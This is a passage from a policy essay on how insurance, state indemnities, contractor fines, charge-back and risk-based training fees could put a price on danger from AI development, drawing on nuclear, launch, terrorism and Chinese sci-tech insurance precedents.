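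Competition between suppliers adds to the pressure to comply with the government. Altman told OpenAI's staff to expect at least one rival, presumably xAI, to do whatever the government wanted. A company that insists on a slower schedule may lose the work to another, whatever its insurer thinks.

### China's state-backed insurance

China is using insurance to make companies bolder. On 2 March 2026 four government agencies published 20 measures to expand "sci-tech insurance", which covers the risks of developing new technology. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to boost high-quality development of sci-tech insurance* (2026) reports that such insurance provided about 8 trillion yuan ($1.16 trillion) of cover in 2025. Trivium China's *MoST calls on insurance industry to support innovation* (2026) quotes a passage that lists AI first among the fields for dedicated insurance products.

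The state backs much of this cover. The guidelines call for a national risk reserve to support insurance in priority sectors, with pilot zones around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta and the Greater Bay Area, according to CSIS. PICC, the country's largest property insurer, is state-controlled. In May, 13 insurers formed China's first shared pool for the AI industry in Shenzhen, covering large models, computing power and uses such as self-driving cars. *共保体加速落地* (薛, 2026), a China Securities Journal report on the spread of these pools, mentions it. The arrangement resembles a government indemnity provided through insurers, because if PICC charges too little, the state, as its owner, bears part of the loss.

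Most of the new products protect the innovator. Trivium lists cover for wasted research spending, failed technology transfers and trials of a product's first batch. This cover makes a company more willing to risk its own money, as intended. It could help safety a little, because a developer that can recover its costs has less reason to release a disappointing product. But it does not make the developer pay for harm to others.

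Cover for risky research itself is also much smaller than the headline 8 trillion yuan. 阎 and 邱's report for a Chinese financial think tank, *2025 科技保险发展分析报告* (2026), distinguishes insurance on technological activities from insurance on the companies that carry them out. Leading insurers' premiums for the first kind had reached only hundreds of millions of yuan in 2025 (100 million yuan is about $15 million). Much of the 8 trillion yuan is therefore probably ordinary business insurance for technology companies.

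A state subsidy for insurance premiums can weaken a developer's incentive to choose a safer design, depending on how the state pays it. Suppose a safer design cuts a developer's premium from 10 million yuan to 5 million. If the state pays 80 per cent of any premium, the developer saves only 1 million yuan by choosing it. If the state pays a fixed 4 million, the developer keeps the whole 5 million saving. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织实施 2026 年首台（套）重大技术装备保险补偿政策的通知* (2026), a notice to manufacturers, bases its insurance subsidy for new industrial equipment on the equipment's value, which is closer to a fixed payment. That scheme does not cover AI models, but a subsidy for AI insurance could copy it.

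Official targets give insurers another reason to be lenient, because an insurer that has to meet a volume target will find it hard to turn customers away. The Shenzhen government's *深圳市关于保险业助力科技创新和产业发展的行动方案*, a draft plan for 2026 to 2028, sets annual targets of more than 5 trillion yuan of cover for technology companies, over three-fifths of the 2025 national total, and at least 30 new insurance products.

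China's pools could still become good safety regulators. Their members share customers rather than compete for them, which removes the pressure that led cyber insurers to ask fewer questions. Some pools for other industries promise to help manage risks before an accident as well as pay afterwards. Wei Li, a finance professor at Renmin University, told 薛 that insurers lack the data and technical expertise to judge new technology, and proposed a shared risk database, subsidies and a compensation fund. The database could improve safety, as Harvard's claims files did for anaesthesia, but the subsidies could work against it unless the pool charges careful developers less than careless ones and the careful developers keep the savings.

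## Can a government carry the risk and still face a price for danger?

A government that buys no insurance can still put a price on danger by charging the people who create it. The US Energy Department does this at its nuclear sites, where contractors do most of the work, including producing nuclear weapons.

### Fines in exchange for an indemnity

The Price-Anderson Act, which governs insurance for commercial reactors, also commits the Department of Energy to pay for nuclear accidents that its contractors cause. With few exceptions, no outside regulator licenses or inspects the department's nuclear sites. GAO's *DOE's Nuclear Safety Enforcement Program Should Be Strengthened* (1999) explains that in 1988 Congress enlarged the indemnity and extended it to every contractor that could owe damages for a nuclear accident. In exchange, Congress let the department fine contractors for breaking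 nuclear safety rules.

The original limit was $100,000 per violation. The Department of Energy's *Civil Penalty Tables* (2025) lists an inflation-adjusted limit of $262,614, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Fines that large could change a contractor's decisions. If skipping the $5 million precaution in the earlier example broke a rule, the contractor could owe more than $5 million in fines after 20 days.

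Actual fines have been much smaller. The department began enforcement only in 1996, and by mid-1999 it had taken 33 actions and imposed $1.8 million in fines. A third of that was waived because Congress had exempted seven laboratory contractors by name and the department had exempted other non-profit educational institutions. In 1988 the laboratories' contractors were reimbursed only for their costs, and Congress feared that they would leave nuclear research if they could have to pay fines from their own assets. By 2001 almost all the non-profit contractors could also earn fees, so GAO no longer saw a reason for the exemption. Congress ended it for new contracts in 2005, and the U.S. Code now limits a non-profit contractor's fines to one year's fees.

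Fines also enforce only written rules, whereas an underwriter can charge more for a danger that no rule mentions. By 1999 the department had issued enforceable rules in two of the eleven safety areas it had planned, and it did not finish until 2001.

Penalties are still uncommon. The Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Year-End Report* (2025) lists 18 enforcement outcomes, of which ten were warning letters and four were preliminary notices of violation, the usual first step towards a fine. Both nuclear safety cases ended in warning letters. One of them concerned a series of events at the Hanford site in Washington State, including a spray of radioactively contaminated liquid that hit workers. The department sometimes waives a fine when it has already cut the contractor's fee, so the fines understate what contractors lose.

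Enforcement can also be slow. The Department of Energy's *Final Notice of Violation, Mid-America Conversion Services, LLC* (2026) concerned failures from 2019 to 2022. An insurer that renews a policy every year could have raised its price several times in that period.

GAO concluded in 1999, based on informed judgement rather than a measurement of accidents, that the programme made safety problems more visible and put more emphasis on correcting them. The programme also relies on contractors to report their own violations, so it needs employees who feel safe to speak up. GAO (2016) found that the department had issued only two violation notices for unlawful retaliation in 20 years. In 2019 Congress made explicit that the fines cover retaliation against nuclear safety whistleblowers. Camden (2026), in *GAO Urges DOE to Set Clearer Standards for Cleanup Oversight*, reports that the department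 lacks clear criteria for evaluating contractor oversight at three nuclear cleanup sites.

### Making the agency at fault pay

The Energy Department cannot fine itself under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedural Rules for DOE Nuclear Activities* (1993). The rules apply to any "person", a term that includes companies, states and other government agencies but excludes the department.

Under charge-back, a central fund pays the victim and then recovers the money from the agency at fault. The Judgment Fund does not do this after most accidents, but the government does it when its employees are hurt at work. The Labor Department pays their compensation and bills each agency yearly. The agency normally pays more than a year later, after including the cost in its budget request to Congress. A manager who buys safer equipment today may therefore have changed jobs before the savings appear.

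A 2002 law also requires agencies to repay the Judgment Fund for discrimination and retaliation cases. An agency that fails to repay faces no fine, but the Treasury publishes the failure. Both schemes cover the whole federal government, so there are no similar agencies outside them to compare. They probably share the strengths and weaknesses of experience rating in private workers' compensation, including the temptation to discourage claims instead of preventing injuries.

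England's health service charges hospitals before anything goes wrong. Hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, pay into a state fund that covers negligence claims. Since 2018, trusts with maternity units have paid an extra 10 per cent on the maternity part of their contribution. A trust that completes ten safety actions, such as training its maternity staff together for emergencies, gets the extra money back, plus a share of what other trusts forfeited. A trust that pays £5 million a year for maternity cover would have an extra £500,000 at stake.

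This is close to the discount that anaesthetists in Massachusetts received for using monitors, and it avoids the delay of charge-back. But trusts largely certify their own compliance. In the scheme's first year Shrewsbury and Telford, a trust already under investigation over baby deaths, qualified for almost £1 million. An insurer that gave discounts so easily would lose money on claims. The state fund does too, but the officials who run it don't lose any of their own money.

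### An insured layer below the state

American rules for commercial rocket launches combine an official estimate of the danger with a private premium. *More Than a Wing and a Prayer* (Brennan, Kousky and Macauley, 2009) describes how the system worked at the time. For each launch, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used the rocket's record and the number of people near its path to calculate a "maximum probable loss" to the public, aiming for a figure that losses had about a 1 in 10 million chance of exceeding.

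The operator had to insure that amount, up to $500 million, or show that it could pay. The government covered losses above that, up to $1.5 billion, and the operator was liable again for anything beyond. A more reliable rocket or an emptier flight path could reduce the calculated loss and therefore the insurance the operator had to buy. If the FAA's estimate was right, the government's promise was worth only about $150 per launch ($1.5 billion times 1 in 10 million). Brennan and colleagues were puzzled that the industry had lobbied for it.

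The operator built the rocket, but the Air Force ran the launch and could destroy a rocket that went off course. Brennan and colleagues modelled this arrangement and concluded that splitting the cost of damage probably weakened both sides' reasons to take care. The Air Force might also destroy rockets too readily, since it did not pay for the lost satellites. They preferred a government promise to cover all the damage to the public, but only for operators that had taken due care. This works only if officials can observe how much care operators take. The model remains untested, because by 2009 no American launch had led to a claim from the public.

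Suppliers and armed forces split control of military AI in a similar way. A state could promise to cover an AI supplier's liabilities only if the supplier had completed agreed tests. The supplier would then have a strong reason to complete them, and the state would have a reason to use the model carefully because it would owe the whole bill. But as Brennan and colleagues point out, the Air Force may not feel responsible for taxpayers' money, and the same could be true of an army.

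A probable loss would be harder to calculate for an AI system than for a rocket, which has a flight record and a planned route. The liability rules did not cover government satellite launches, because the government insured itself.

### When the state insures other people

Governments that insure private risks often charge too little, too late or without regard to precautions. After the September 11 attacks, Congress required insurers to offer terrorism cover for commercial buildings and promised to share the losses. Anne Gron and Alan Sykes set out the original terms in the magazine Regulation (2002). The government would pay 90 per cent of losses above $10 billion and leave the market after three years, but the programme was still running in 2026.

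The government charges insurers nothing in advance for its share of the losses. Carpenter explains that after an attack the Treasury must recover much or all of its spending through a surcharge on commercial insurance premiums, if total insured losses stay below a legal threshold. The surcharge protects taxpayers, but it gives landlords no reason to prevent an attack, because a landlord who had installed barriers would pay the same rate as one who had done nothing.

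Gron and Sykes also warned that political pressure can prolong subsidised cover. Soon after the attacks, private insurers were again willing to insure airlines against damage on the ground, but the airlines objected to the price and governments extended their temporary schemes.

Federal flood insurance had a similar problem. Brennan and colleagues note that the government subsidised many policies and did not set premiums high enough to cover a disaster like Hurricane Katrina. Cheap cover makes living on a flood plain more attractive. In 2021 the programme began to base premiums on each property's own risk, but the law limits most increases to 18 per cent a year. An owner whose premium should rise from $1,000 to $4,000 would first pay the full price at the ninth annual increase.

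### A fee for training a dangerous model

Trout and colleagues argue that a government that promises in advance to cover AI catastrophes can ask for something in return, such as better security, more openness or a premium. They note that the US government has made a modest profit on its nuclear indemnities. But the fees did little for safety. Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the government multiplied each reactor's maximum power by a fixed rate, so an operator could lower its fee only by building a smaller reactor.

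Trout proposes requiring any developer training a model above a certain size to join a government programme that covers disasters too large for private insurers. The developer would pay a fee for each training run, based on its risk. In the running example, the fee would be $50 million, and the $5 million precaution would halve it. Because developers would pay before any disaster happened, the fee could also discourage them from risking human extinction, which would leave nobody to make a claim.

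A government agency would estimate the damage from each kind of disaster, and a yearly survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate the probability. To encourage honesty, Trout would use a scoring method, the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. If 30 per cent of experts choose "1 in 1,000" but respondents on average predicted 15 per cent, that answer earns a bonus based on log(30/15). People tend to overestimate how many others share their view, so an expert's honest opinion is the answer most likely to be more common than predicted.

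Developers would still profit from understating the danger, because lower estimates mean lower fees. Trout suggests much larger rewards for honesty, or ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. Under the second remedy, however, a developer could gain by exaggerating the danger of its rivals' models. Trout would make independent experts the large majority of respondents, fine collusion and reward whistleblowers.

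Trout would return some of the money through a matching formula that favors safety research with many backers. The formula adds up the square roots of the contributions to a project, then squares the sum to get the project's total funding. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If one developer gave the whole $4 million, the government would add nothing.

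The proposal addresses the weakness of nuclear fees only if its survey can distinguish careful developers from careless ones. In Trout's sample question, experts estimate how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computation. A fee based on those estimates alone would discourage large training runs without rewarding better containment. Trout accepts that the scoring method and the matching formula need more testing. Unlike underwriters, the experts would lose no money if their estimates were wrong.

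### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Insurers could give the government better estimates of the damage. In the terrorism exercise that Carpenter wants to copy for AI, the Treasury describes one imaginary attack a year and asks insurers to estimate their losses. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a fuel-laden cargo plane over data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90 per cent respond. The estimated losses from one imaginary attack on nuclear power plants were more than $240 billion.

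The whole terrorism programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year to run, so an AI version would be cheap. It would use the habits of people who estimate losses for a living, and Carpenter expects it to restrain exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers. However, nobody pays a higher premium because of the answers, so the exercise would not by itself discourage anyone from taking risks. It could supply the damage figure for a fee like Trout's.

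### Who could charge a secret programme?

These schemes differ in how much an outsider would need to know about a secret AI programme, and in who could make it pay.

| Scheme | Who would need access to secrets? | Who could enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for contractors | Inspectors with security clearance | The agency that hired the contractor |
| Charge-back | Whoever settles the claims | Congress, by refusing to refill the agency's budget |
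| Refunds for meeting standards | Inspectors with security clearance | Whoever holds the money |
| Insurance for a calculated loss | A regulator and a few underwriters | A regulator that can forbid the activity |
| Fee for each training run | Enough independent experts to judge the risk | A fee collector outside the programme |
| Pricing imaginary disasters | Nobody, because the scenarios can be invented | The Treasury can compel insurers, but not the programme |

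Fines can work in secret places. In 2025 the Energy Department took enforcement action over banned devices in secure areas at the Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories. But the enforcers are close to the people they police. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that makes nuclear weapons, cited its own contractor in its *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2026) over an accident in which a worker lost a thumb. The head of the Navy's reactor programme is also the enforcement director for its reactors. A senior official responsible for an activity can also exempt it from many of the safety rules if this creates no undue risk.

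Congress could attach similar fines to any indemnity it gave an AI contractor. These fines would be easier to enforce than fines on the agency itself, and they would work best if the inspectors answered to someone other than the programme's leaders. They would not address the risks that officials create by choosing how to use the model.

Charge-back requires little secret information, but it comes late and misses any harm that victims cannot sue over, which includes most harm in combat. Trout's fee would come early enough, and Trout argues that a survey lets developers reveal how dangerous a model is without revealing how it works. That method would be harder to use for a secret programme, because the scoring needs most respondents to be honest and independent, and nearly everyone who knew the model well would work for the programme.

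A panel with security clearances, outside the programme's chain of command, could set the fee instead, and the law could require the programme to pay it from its own budget. The fee could be public even if the reasons for it were secret. In wartime, the president could ask Congress for enough extra money to cover the fee, and if Congress agreed, the programme would lose its financial reason to be careful. But Congress would have to approve the money knowing how dangerous the panel thought the programme was.
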